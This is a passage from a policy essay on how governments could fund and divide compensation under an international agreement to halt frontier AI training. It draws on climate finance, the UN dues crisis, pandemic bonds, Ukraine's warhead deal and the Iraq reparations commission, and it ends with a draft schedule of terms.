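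Later entrants could receive money and access by formula, and help training the smaller models the agreement still allows. For example, a shared pool of computing power inside inspected data centres could support models for local languages, which Dennis and colleagues say today's leading systems serve less well than English. Training such models would give countries some technical independence without a frontier laboratory. *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, a summary by the commentator Antoine Buteau, says Plan A goes further and lets many countries catch up to near the frontier. A halt can't offer that without letting those countries train larger models.

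States would disagree about how to divide the benefits. Suppose the parties had $1 billion of computing time a year to give to 150 states. An equal split would give each about $6.7 million. A split by population would give India about $225 million and Iceland about $60,000. France, home of the developer Mistral, would receive about $10 million, too little to justify giving up a national AI industry. Pressure could supply part of the incentive, since Finke expects signatories to push every state that could host frontier development to join.

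A country like France would probably care more about having a vote on when the halt ended, because that vote would decide when it could try again. The United States and China could offer it a vote without spending anything. But Scher and colleagues want to keep the governing council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and each new member would make quick changes harder.

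## Who contributes, and keeping the money available

Someone has to pay for everything a halt might offer states and developers, except a vote, which costs the other parties nothing. Climate finance is the largest recent attempt to collect money of this kind from governments, and most arguments about it concern terms that negotiators left out of the original promise.

### The $100 billion promise

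At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. They later extended the goal to 2025. The money could be public or private, and could come directly from governments or through development banks. Negotiators didn't set how much each country should contribute or define what counted toward the goal.

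The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks the total at the donors' request. It counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. According to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), the total first passed the $100 billion goal in 2022, at $115.9 billion, and reached $136.7 billion in 2024. Donors were $16.7 billion short in 2020, but nobody could say which governments had paid too little, because none had promised a particular sum.

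Three groups of researchers have counted the 2024 money and reached very different totals.

| What counts | 2024 total, $ billion |
|---|---|
| All finance that rich countries provided or mobilised (OECD) | 136.7 |
| Public finance only, without export credits (OECD) | 101.6 |
| Public finance traceable to an actual payment (ONE Data) | 60.4 |
| Value given away for climate purposes (Oxfam) | 32.5–44.5 |

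The gap between the second and third totals is mostly due to timing and records. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026), from the research group ONE Data, matched commitments to payments and found that donors committed $29.2 billion more in 2024 than they paid out that year. About half of this is money still to come, since donors usually pay years after they commit. Most of the rest is commitments with no recorded payment. Another $11.9 billion in the OECD's total does not appear in the donors' own project records.

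Oxfam's much lower figure depends on how it counts loans. Suppose a government lends $100 million for ten years at 1% when it could have lent at 4%. It gives up $3 million a year, worth about $24 million today, but it can report the full $100 million as climate finance. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* puts loans at $69 billion of the $106 billion in public finance for 2024, many of them on market terms. A separate note on method for Oxfam, *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), counts only the part of each loan that is a gift. By that measure, development banks gave away at most 22% of the amount reported for them, and individual governments at most 64%.

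The other dispute is over relabelled aid. Donors record whether climate is a project's main or secondary aim, then choose what percentage of the cost to report. When climate is a secondary aim, Canada and New Zealand count 30%, and other donors count more. A $20 million irrigation scheme might therefore add $6 million to one donor's total and $10 million or more to another's. Rivera and colleagues found that a single high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the off-grid solar projects in developing countries combined.

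Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the OECD's totals follow the rules donors chose for themselves. The parties never agreed on what to audit, so an auditor couldn't have settled the disagreement.

An AI fund would face the same problem with contributions in kind. If American companies supplied access to their models and Washington counted it at list price, a $6.6 billion contribution might cost them less than $1 billion in computing, at Anthropic's margins in the first half of 2026. A drafter can prevent this by counting access at the cost of the chips and electricity, and by counting only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift.

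### The $300 billion goal and what followed

In Baku in November 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on everyone, including private investors, to raise the total to $1.3 trillion. They again set no share for any individual country. Kowalzig and colleagues note that governments did not settle how much of the $300 billion developed countries would have to provide, or whether voluntary contributions from developing countries would count towards it. All finance from the development banks now counts, whereas the old goal included only the part attributable to developed countries, so some of the increase will come from the new way of counting.

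India's delegate, Chandni Raina, objected that night, calling the decision an "optical illusion" and complaining that the chair had declared it adopted before she could speak. Hindustan Times' *Far from meeting developing nations’ needs* reports that negotiators from India and several other developing countries called the sum "too little, too late", and that developing countries had put their needs at $600 billion a year or more.

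Donors also complained about who has to contribute. The UN still uses a 1992 division between developed and developing countries, so it doesn't count China, the world's second-largest economy, as a developed contributor. In October 2026 the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said any discussion of new money from the EU was doomed. news.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"* reports that the remark was taken as aimed at China and the Gulf states, and that Austria's environment minister also wants more countries to pay.

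The new goal has not stopped pledges from falling. The United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and most other donors' multi-year pledges expired in 2025. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that only five countries have made new ones, and Britain is the only major donor among them. Pledges of public money for the next few years come to $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. In July Britain said it would switch some of its contributions from grants to loans and use the savings to help cap domestic bus fares, according to *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026). A loan counts as much towards the goal as a grant of the same size, so the reported total need not fall.

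Governments agreed in 2022 to create a loss and damage fund for countries hit by climate disasters, and the first pledges came a year later in Dubai. Donors avoided wording that admitted liability, so contributions are voluntary. By late 2025 they had pledged a little under $800 million, much of which had not reached the fund. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that the fund has received 176 requests for $2.8 billion from 119 countries. Even if paid in full, the pledges would cover less than 30% of that amount.

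The much older Adaptation Fund also relies on voluntary money. It raised $50.2 million in pledges in November 2026 against an annual target of $300 million, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*. Spain pledged more than half of it, and the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing.

The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, COP31, ran almost two days over and ended without an overall agreement. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text because it did not clearly mention fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries also criticised the lack of progress on finance. Governments did adopt 46 narrower decisions, including a work programme on finance for 2027–2028.

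Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that delegates failed to agree on a baseline for an earlier promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035. The amount promised depends heavily on that baseline. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* puts reported adaptation finance at $34.7 billion in 2024, $5.8 billion short of double the 2019 level. Tripling the 2019 level would therefore mean about $61 billion a year, and tripling the 2024 level about $104 billion. Tripling the doubled 2019 level would mean about $120 billion, the target that delegates discussed in Antalya but didn't adopt. Tripling Oxfam's estimate of what donors really gave in 2024 would mean between $44 billion and $54 billion.

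### Three ways to divide $30 billion a year

Drafters can avoid the worst of this by writing the contribution shares into the standby agreement. Suppose a halt costs the parties $30 billion a year, almost nine times the UN's regular budget.

The UN scale is the easiest to copy, and the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site would use a version of it. The UN scale starts from national income, reduces the share of poor and indebted countries, and caps any one country at 22%, which only the United States reaches. China pays 20%, and the EU's 27 members together pay about 22%.

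The parties could instead divide the cost by computing power, on the principle that whoever has built the most AI should pay the most to control it. There is no agreed count of the world's AI chips by country, so the table uses assumed shares of 72% for the United States, 8% for China and 5% for the EU. The US and Chinese shares match Parrack's ratio of nine to one.

Another principle is that each country should pay in proportion to what it gains from a lower risk of catastrophe. If a halt reduces everyone's chance of dying by the same amount and every life counts equally, the gain is proportional to population. Economists usually value a reduction in risk by what people would pay for it, which rises with income. If that amount rises in proportion to income, a country's gain is proportional to its total income, which is roughly its economic output. The table shows both versions, using approximate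 current shares.

| Billions of dollars a year | United States | China | EU | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| Computing power | 21.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Benefit, by output | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Benefit, by population | 1.3 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 21.9 |

European governments would object to the UN scale because they would pay as much as the United States for a problem that American companies mostly created. China would object to paying like a rich country, as it has at climate talks for decades. India, with a share of 1.1%, would owe about $330 million a year, more than nine times its present UN dues. Washington would probably prefer this row to any other it could defend in public.

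The United States would object strongly to basing contributions on computing power. It would be paying 72% of the bill for an agreement that froze its lead, while every other country got the same protection for far less. Countries would also dispute where chips belong, since American companies own data centres in Europe and the Gulf. If the parties counted chips by location, owners could shift the bill between countries by moving them. Governments would have a reason to report fewer chips, though inspectors would be counting them anyway. The rule's advantage is that it would make building more expensive if shares followed each year's chip count, because a country that added chips before a halt would also add to its bill.

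Poor countries would reject the population version, because countries outside the three big economies would pay almost three-quarters of the cost. The output version looks much more reasonable, but it assumes that governments agree about the danger, and a government that thought the risk was small could say it gained little. If the United States claimed half the benefit that its output implies, its payment would fall from $7.8 billion to about $4.5 billion, and the others would have to make up the difference. Nobody can check such a claim, so the shares have to be based on output, whatever governments say they believe.

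Averaging the computing and output rows gives $14.7 billion for the United States, $3.8 billion for China, $3.5 billion for the EU and $8.1 billion for everyone else. This split might be a reasonable opening offer, but the American share depends largely on whether the same pool pays American companies.

### When the largest payers are also the largest claimants

Suppose $20 billion of the $30 billion compensates owners of AI chips and the other $10 billion buys access to AI for countries outside the three big economies. Under the standard training share described earlier, compensation for hardware is proportional to the number of chips owned, so American owners would receive 72% of the $20 billion. The table shows each group's net gain or loss.

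| Billions of dollars a year | United States | China | EU | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to its chip owners | 14.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Access to AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Net result, UN scale | +7.8 | −4.4 | −5.6 | +2.2 |
| Net result, computing power | −7.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | +8.5 |

If contributions followed the UN scale, the United States would make a profit of $7.8 billion a year, and European taxpayers would help compensate some of the world's most valuable companies. It's hard to imagine a European parliament voting for that, or Congress voting for a fund that sent money to Alibaba.

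If countries paid in proportion to their computing power, this transfer would disappear, because each would contribute to the $20 billion what its own chip owners received. But then the money would not need to pass through an international fund. Each government could compensate its own owners under a schedule agreed by all the parties, and the fund would collect only the $10 billion. On the UN scale, the United States would pay $2.2 billion of that, China $2.0 billion, the EU $2.2 billion and everyone else $3.6 billion. The United States would also pay its own chip owners $14.4 billion, for a total of $16.6 billion.

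A drawback of this arrangement is that each side pays its own companies, whereas in the two-state example the follower paid the leader to make the halt worthwhile. The parties could still make a transfer by changing their shares of the common fund. If China paid $3 billion instead of $2 billion and the United States paid $1.2 billion, Beijing would in effect have given Washington $1 billion without paying an American company directly. The agreement would also have to specify whether the host government or the owner's government pays for an American data centre abroad, because each might otherwise leave it to the other.

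### Keeping the money available

Agreeing on each government's share does little good if governments don't pay when the halt begins. Climate donors rely mostly on annual budgets and voluntary pledges, and the Montreal fund's donors have just cut its budget well below the experts' estimate. The parties to a halt could instead agree to binding annual dues, deposit money in advance, promise to pay on demand, or collect the money from developers.

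**Assessed dues.** The UN Charter obliges members to pay their dues, but the organisation came close to running out of money this year. In July its finance chief said it had no cash beyond August (The Hitavada, *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’*, 2026). The United States owed about $2 billion from previous years and was withholding money partly for ideological reasons. China had yet to pay about $430 million. Both paid large sums in September. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) puts the remaining arrears at $1.46 billion for the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping. One country owes over 90% of the regular budget arrears, and two countries owe about 88% of the peacekeeping arrears.

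The main penalty for not paying UN dues is that a member two full years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly. The United States has usually paid enough to avoid this, and it would keep its Security Council veto even if it lost that vote. The two countries most likely to fall behind on payments to an AI fund would also be the two that the halt can't do without, so the other members could hardly expel them.

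The UN's accounting rules worsened its finances by requiring it to return unspent money to members, even when the money was unspent only because members had never paid it. The General Assembly suspended that rule in June. A halt fund should keep what it doesn't spend, especially if the payments needed to keep the parties in the agreement rise over time, as they do in Gan's model.

**Escrow.** The parties deposit money with a neutral custodian, who releases it when a halt begins. The Algiers Accords, which ended the Iranian hostage crisis in 1981, set up a similar arrangement. Iran left $1 billion of its unfrozen money in an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims, and promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. A tribunal in The Hague decided the claims, and Americans received more than $2 billion. Iran let the account fall below the minimum in the 1990s, but by then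 it had paid most of the awards.

The Iranian scheme was easy to fund because Iran's money was already under American control. For a halt, governments would have to raise the money themselves. If they borrowed $10 billion at 4% and deposited it at 3.5%, the net cost would be $50 million a year. But finance ministries would have to find the whole $10 billion in one budget, for an event that may never happen. Ecuador's trust fund for leaving the Yasuní oil in the ground received almost nothing, although it had a respected trustee.

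China would also worry about where the money was held. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Switzerland, the obvious neutral custodian, joined them. Both sides might accept a small deposit that covered the first six months, with later payments coming from another source.

**Callable guarantees.** Governments could instead promise to pay on demand, as members of the World Bank's main lending arm do. Those members have paid in only about 7% of the capital they subscribed. The bank can call for the rest if it can't repay its own debts, but it has never had to. A similar arrangement for a $10 billion fund would need about $0.7 billion in cash and $9.3 billion in promises.

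A guarantee costs little until someone calls it, so it is easy to sign, but until then nobody knows how well it would work. Congress would have to approve most of an American payment when the call came, in the middle of a crisis and perhaps under a president who hadn't signed the agreement. A halt would also be certain to trigger every guarantee, whereas the World Bank's members do not expect theirs to be called. The drafters could reduce the risk by asking each legislature to approve the money when it ratifies the agreement, leaving only the payment date undecided.

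**Levies on developers.** Governments could also collect the money from developers before a halt. In 2016, banks in the euro area began paying into a common fund for failing banks, and they took eight years to reach its target of about €78 billion. Developers could pay a percentage of their training spending into a similar fund.

The training share of the $12 billion cluster costs $1.8 billion a year. If the fund promised to pay half the owner's loss when a halt begins, it would owe $0.9 billion. With a 10% chance of a halt each year, that promise would cost the fund about $90 million a year on average, which a 5% levy on training spending would cover. The developer would be buying insurance at a fair price, and the promise would no longer reward it for building more, because each new cluster would add as much to its levies as to its expected compensation. The levy also deals with the odd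 position of the United States, since American developers would pay for their own cover.

The calculation works only if the levy is based on the right probability of a halt. If the levy is set for a 10% chance and developers privately expect 30%, the promised compensation still gives them a financial incentive to build. After two years the fund would hold only $180 million against a claim of $900 million, so a halt in 2028 would also require guarantees or deposits.

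Governments would also have to keep the money separate from their ordinary budgets. American power companies paid a fee on nuclear electricity from 1983 to 2014 so that the government would dispose of their waste. The fund grew to more than $40 billion, but the government has never opened a permanent disposal site and can't spend the money without approval from Congress. Developers that had paid into an AI fund for years would feel entitled to the money, and an ordinary budget vote shouldn't be able to take it away.

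### The pandemic bonds

Governments can also buy insurance from private investors, and they have tried this for pandemics. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic showed how slowly donors respond, the World Bank set up an emergency facility for the poorest countries, and in 2017 it bought $425 million of insurance. Investors put up $320 million by buying bonds, and insurers covered the other $105 million. Investors earned interest but would lose some or all of their money to the affected countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. Donors, mainly Germany and Japan, paid the premiums.

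The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out the conditions for a coronavirus payout. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. There had to be at least 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the bank, including at least 20 in each of two or more countries. Laboratories had to confirm more than 20% of cases, and case numbers in those countries had to be growing exponentially. An independent company, AIR Worldwide, checked the numbers.

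The 12 weeks ended in late March 2020. AIR first ruled that investors owed nothing. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic* puts that ruling 122 days after the outbreak began. In its next report, AIR found that the growth condition had been met on 31 March, and on 27 April the facility allocated the money to 64 countries. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) says the money did not reach them until mid-May, though investors had received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February. According to the World Bank, the last of the money arrived by 30 September.

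The payout was $195.84 million, less than half of the $425 million. Investors in the riskier class, worth $150 million, had agreed to lose all their money in a severe coronavirus outbreak. Investors in the safer class, worth $275 million, had agreed to lose only 16.67%, or $45.84 million, because most of that class covered influenza. The 64 countries received an average of about $3 million each.

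Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the insurance returned more than it cost. But it paid nothing for the 2018–2019 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of the deaths were in a second country. The facility's separate cash fund, which had no such conditions, paid $61.4 million for outbreaks there, within days of approval. *The devil's in the detail* quotes the economist Lawrence Summers, who called the facility "an embarrassing mistake". The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

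The conditions for payment could be simpler for a halt, because governments would announce it. The fund could pay the first instalment when the council activates the agreement, before losses are calculated, and correct the amount later. Each extra condition would add another point at which payment could be refused.

But the same simplicity makes private insurance a poor fit. Investors can sell cover against a virus because neither side controls it, whereas the governments that bought cover against a halt would decide when to start one. Investors also like catastrophe bonds because earthquakes and epidemics rarely move share prices, but a halt would lower AI companies' share prices on the same day. Donors paid about 8% of the cover each year for the pandemic insurance. At that rate, $30 billion of cover against a halt would cost about $2.5 billion a year, and investors would probably ask for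 much more because of these two risks.

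## What to leave until after the halt, and a draft schedule of terms

Even with money set aside, governments would have to decide who gets how much, and they can't settle all of that in advance. Two large settlements of the 1990s began only once it was clear who had lost what. Ukraine bargained over payment for nuclear weapons already on its soil, and a UN commission paid the victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

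### Ukraine's uranium

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, built for long-range missiles and bombers, and some 2,500 smaller tactical ones. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former American diplomat, reports that in return for them Ukraine wanted assurances about its security and borders, the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and a say in how the weapons were dismantled. The uranium was valuable because Russia could dilute it into fuel for power stations.

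Keeping the weapons was a poor alternative for Ukraine. Early in 1992 its officers advised ministries that this would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and that many of the weapons would reach the end of their service life within the decade. The government never publicised the review, perhaps because this would have weakened its bargaining position. A developer claiming compensation would have a similar reason to keep quiet about what its idle chips could earn.

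The tactical warheads went to Russia by May 1992, before anyone had agreed a price. In September 1993 the Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the strategic warheads too and receive reactor fuel in exchange. The deal collapsed almost at once, partly because of a dispute over whether it covered "all" the warheads. In November Ukraine's parliament approved the main arms treaty but attached conditions, one of which implied Ukraine had to give up only 42% of the warheads.

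The United States then took a larger part in the talks, and the three presidents signed a deal on 14 January 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union ended. The deal required that, within ten months, Russia deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine hand over at least 200 warheads. The Russian atomic ministry was short of cash, so the United States advanced it $60 million against future uranium purchases, and also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling.

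The presidents left one sum open. In a private letter, Boris Yeltsin promised to pay for the uranium in the tactical warheads and to settle the amount within four months. Russia wanted this kept secret so that other former Soviet republics wouldn't ask for the same. In less than a month, officials agreed that Russia would pay by writing off $400–520 million of Ukraine's debts, some of which Ukraine might never have paid. A dispute over the write-off in May 1996 threatened the last shipments, but the final trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

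In January 2014, for the deal's twentieth anniversary, Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* called it a win for all three countries and judged that Ukraine's key demands had been met. Russia began seizing Crimea the next month and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that Ukraine had given up its weapons and had no security either. In 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the security assurances signed in Budapest in December 1994 a monument to short-sightedness.

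Russia delivered the fuel to Ukraine, but the security assurances failed. American officials had deliberately worded them so that they were not legally binding. In a halt, payment for idle chips resembles the fuel, because the parties can count what they owe and deliver it in instalments. A later payment could do little about a state's fear of falling behind a rival, which resembles Ukraine's fear of Russia.

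### Claims against Iraq

In 1991 the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for direct losses from its invasion of Kuwait and created the UN Compensation Commission, funded by a share of Iraq's oil exports. *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022) transmits the commission's final report to the Security Council, covering nearly 31 years. Claimants filed about 2.7 million claims for $352 billion. The commission awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of the amount claimed, on roughly 1.5 million claims. It finished judging claims in 2005 and made the last payment in January 2022.

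| Claim | Successful claims | Awarded, $ billion | How the commission decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced departure from Iraq or Kuwait | 852,499 | 3.1 | Fixed sum, $2,500 a person or $5,000 a family |
| Serious injury or a death in the family | 3,935 | 0.01 | Fixed sum, mostly after checking each case |
| Personal losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | 5.2 | In bulk |
| Larger personal losses | 10,673 | 3.5 | One at a time |
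| Companies | 3,703 | 26.4 | One at a time |
| Governments and international bodies | 290 | 14.1 | One at a time |

Fixed sums worked well for the small claims, and by September 2000 the commission had fully paid the people in the departure and small-loss groups who had filed on time. But fewer than 4,000 claims from companies and governments accounted for 77% of the money, and the commission had to examine each one. The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations* puts the largest award at $14.7 billion, to Kuwait's state oil company for wells that Iraqi troops had set on fire.

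An AI halt would produce an even more lopsided set of claims, so a formula covering only small claims would save little time. Large claims for chips should be easier to standardise than claims for burning oil wells, because chips of one model are nearly identical and owners have invoices. The commission struggled where records were missing. Governments claimed about $85 billion for environmental damage and received $5.3 billion, and one difficulty was that few people had measured the region's environment before the war. For the same reason, a register of chips would have to exist before a halt.

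Iraq had lost a war and accepted liability, and for years the Security Council controlled its oil income. No outside body would have that power over the United States or China. The UN Compensation Commission is therefore a useful guide to processing claims but a poor guide to making a powerful state pay them.

### Which terms to fix now

Some terms cost more to settle late because people can profit while those terms are unsettled. Others depend on prices that nobody will know until a halt begins. The draft schedule below sorts the terms on that basis. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

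| Term | Draft | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Who may claim | Owners of AI chips and companies with binding chip contracts, each from its own government | Now |
| Cut-off date | The day governments announced talks; later replacements qualify up to the same dollar value | Now |
| Measure of loss | Cost of training chips left idle, using a standard training share, chip life and deduction for rent | Now |
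| Contribution shares | Each government pays its own owners; the UN scale divides a common fund for access to AI | Now |
| Who decides | A council activates the halt; a standing claims panel sets the sums | Now |
| Payment rate | 40–55% of the measured loss, 50% unless the parties agree otherwise | As a range |
| Cap per developer | $2–4 billion a year, $3 billion unless the parties agree otherwise | As a range |
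| Common fund | $8–12 billion a year, $10 billion unless the parties agree otherwise | As a range |
| States' strategic losses | No sum; talks begin within six months | Left open |
| Payment after month 36 | No sum; talks begin at month 24 | Left open |

The cut-off date has to be fixed before the halt because without one, a developer could add to its claim every day the talks continued. The measure of loss also has to be fixed early, because each side will know which measure favours it as soon as the halt begins. For the example company in the measurement section, the fall in share value was 83 times the loss on the cluster, and no mediator could bridge that gap. Contribution shares have to be fixed early because a government that is already benefiting from the halt can wait for others to pay.

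The draft leaves out the cost of interrupted training runs, although inspectors could verify it. A training run lasts months, but a standby agreement might wait years for activation. By then, any run begun before the cut-off date would have finished, so the date couldn't stop developers from starting runs just to be paid for their interruption.

The terms should set only ranges for the payment rate and cap, because fair values depend on rents and chip prices at the time. The upper limit for the rate is 55%, just below the roughly 56% at which the developer in the earlier example would have built a cluster that lost money. The lower limit of 40% is more of a guess, meant to leave developers better off than a lawsuit they would probably lose. On the example cluster, a two-year halt causes a measured loss of $1.8 billion, so the range allows payments of $0.72–0.99 billion and leaves $0.27 billion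 to negotiate. A 50% rate applies from the first day, so a government can't get a lower rate by refusing to meet.

The schedule leaves compensation for strategic losses and payment after three years open. Giving a range for strategic losses would do more harm than leaving them open, because every claimant would treat the bottom of the range as its due. A state's loss depends on whether it could have controlled the AI it gave up, and the parties disagree about that. Payment after three years is open because, if chips last four years, one that was a year old at the start will have worn out by then. The remaining loss is the business a developer would have done with models nobody trained. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher of MIRI, 2025) says it might take decades of research before developers could safely resume, and no finance ministry would agree to unlimited payments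 for that long.

An open term still needs a date, a list of attendees and a default outcome if the talks fail. Yeltsin's letter had a deadline and a named payer, and both sides already expected debt relief. Under the draft, if talks on strategic losses fail, nobody owes anything. If talks about the period after month 36 fail, payments for chips stop and the common fund continues at its last level.

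### Reopeners, interim payments and arbitration

A reopener lets the parties renegotiate one named term when a stated condition is met. It should also specify how long they have to agree and what applies in the meantime. For example, the measure of loss assumes that owners re-let half of their idle training capacity. The parties could reopen that assumption if owners as a group re-let less than 35% or more than 65% for two quarters in a row. They would have 90 days to agree on a new figure, and the old one would apply until they did.

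Owners could try to trigger this by leaving chips idle on purpose. Suppose they all leave another fifth of their training capacity idle, and the parties cut the standard deduction from 50% to 30%. The owner of the example cluster would lose $0.36 billion a year in rent and, at a 50% payment rate, gain $0.18 billion in compensation. This would be profitable only if rents had fallen below half of what the chips cost to own.

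A state could do more damage by threatening to leave unless the others reopened everything, which is the kind of pressure Fearon describes. A drafter can limit each reopener to one term and stop payments to any party that suspends its own obligations during the talks, but neither rule would restrain a state that didn't need the money.

The commission's council could review Iraq's contribution rate at every session from October 1991, which in effect gave it a permanent reopener. The rate began at 30% of oil exports. The Security Council cut it to 25% in 2000 to help ordinary Iraqis and to 5% in 2003. Deposits stopped from late 2014 while Iraq fought Islamic State, and resumed in 2018 at 0.5%, rising to 3% by 2020. This flexibility probably helped to keep Iraq paying until the end, but at the claimants' expense. In 1992 the council had decided to pay interest once it had paid the awards, but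 it dropped the idea in 2005, largely for lack of money. At 4% interest, a dollar that arrives 16 years late is worth about 53 cents. A reopener on contributions therefore needs an interest rate, or each postponement is an interest-free loan to the payer.

**Interim payments.** An interim payment gives claimants part of their money based on a few simple facts, and the fund corrects the amount later. The commission paid $2,500 to each successful individual before paying any larger claims, then made payments in rounds of $25,000, $75,000 and several million. Under the draft schedule, each owner would receive a quarter's compensation within 30 days of activation, calculated from the chip register. For the example cluster, that is $112.5 million.

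Claimants can abuse this by overstating their chips and spending the money before anyone checks. The commission found duplicate or excessive awards on about 30,000 claims, worth $82.9 million, and had already paid out most of the money. It asked governments to recover it and deducted some from awards it still owed them, but eventually wrote off $30.1 million. That was only 0.06% of all awards. Deductions are easier when a fund has a few large claimants with more instalments to come. A payer can also abuse the system by stopping after the first instalment. Interest on the unpaid balance discourages this.

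**Binding arbitration.** The parties agree in advance to accept the decision of a neutral panel. Suppose a developer puts its loss at $1.3 billion and its government says $0.9 billion. Arbitrators often settle near the middle, at $1.1 billion here, so each side has a reason to exaggerate. Under final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for players' pay, the panel must choose one of the two figures, so a side that exaggerates risks having the panel choose the other side's figure.

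A party can still sabotage the process by refusing to appoint anyone. The United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a trade dispute can appeal to a body with no members. Under the draft, the parties would appoint the claims panel when they signed the agreement. Members would serve until replaced, and the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague would fill any vacancy that lasted more than 60 days. The panel could rule only on sums under the schedule. Otherwise a state would ask it to put a price on a lost lead, and the parties would end up litigating a term they had left open.

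Arbitration is also slow compared with a short halt. The commission's panels had six months for each batch of claims, and up to 12 or 18 months for unusually large or complex cases.

### When the halt ends or a party leaves

Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he examined sets specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly cover what happens when one member wants to leave. For an AI agreement, he recommends a first term of five years. If the parties couldn't agree by then on the conditions for resuming development, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

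Payments should stop on the day owners may train again. Finke expects the limit on training to rise in steps, so the payments would have to fall in steps too. If the council let owners use a third of their training capacity again, the payment on the example cluster would drop from $450 million to $300 million a year. The council would need to announce the restored share at each step, because owners and governments would otherwise dispute what the new limit was worth. Unspent money in the common fund could stay there for a few years, in case governments activated a second halt, and then go back to contributors in proportion to what they had paid.

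Under general treaty law, a party that leaves keeps what it has already earned and still owes what it already owed. A state could therefore collect payments until the last day of its notice period and then start training. The draft guards against this in three ways. The fund pays for each quarter only after it ends. It holds back 20% of each state's benefits until the halt ends, and a state that leaves forfeits this share. A departing state also owes its contributions until the end of the budget year.

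These clauses would bind small recipients better than large powers. A state that received $200 million a year would forfeit $80 million by leaving after two years, which is little compared with the $2 billion that a chance at a national AI industry was worth to the group of states in the earlier example. The United States would have almost nothing to forfeit, and its departure would cost the common fund $2.2 billion a year. A six-month deposit would cover half of the first year's loss.

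Ukraine and Russia limited this risk by exchanging small lots. The first ten months covered about a tenth of the strategic warheads, so either side could have gained at most one instalment by defaulting. Ukraine could not get a warhead back once Russia had dismantled it. But a developer keeps its chips during a halt and can resume training within days, so the parties to a halt need shorter instalments than Ukraine did.

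Members may also disagree about whether a state has left. Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal. A payment clause can avoid this legal argument by treating a state as having left from the day it gives notice of withdrawal or shuts out inspectors, whichever comes first.

### Six months after an incident

Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident and governments stop training for six months while they investigate. The measured loss on the example cluster is $450 million, and the schedule pays half of that, $225 million, in two instalments.

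The formula assumes that owners find tenants immediately, but finding them might take months. An owner that re-let nothing in the first quarter and half of its training capacity in the second would lose $675 million, and the payment would cover only a third of that. The reopener on re-letting would not help, because the two quarters of evidence it requires would be complete only as the halt ended. A drafter could phase in the deduction, taking nothing off for the first month or two, but some developers can switch their chips to serving customers almost at once and would be overpaid.

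The payment could also be too generous. Idle chips may outlast their standard life, and a developer could resume an interrupted run from a saved copy, so most of the work already done would keep its value.

The developer that caused the accident would collect its $225 million like everyone else. Excluding it would give every developer a reason to hide accidents. It may be better to pay the money into an account that courts could use to compensate victims.

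A six-month halt may also turn into a longer one, so the schedule should count months across consecutive halts. Otherwise governments could restart the 36-month clock, or avoid it, by calling each extension a new halt.

### Five years between the United States and China

A five-year halt matches Finke's recommended term. The measured loss on the cluster is $0.9 billion a year for three years, or $2.7 billion in total, and the schedule pays half of that, $1.35 billion. It pays nothing in the last two years because the chips will have worn out.

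The total depends on the standard chip life, and developers' interests change with the length of the halt. The table gives the measured loss in billions of dollars, assuming half of the training capacity is re-let.

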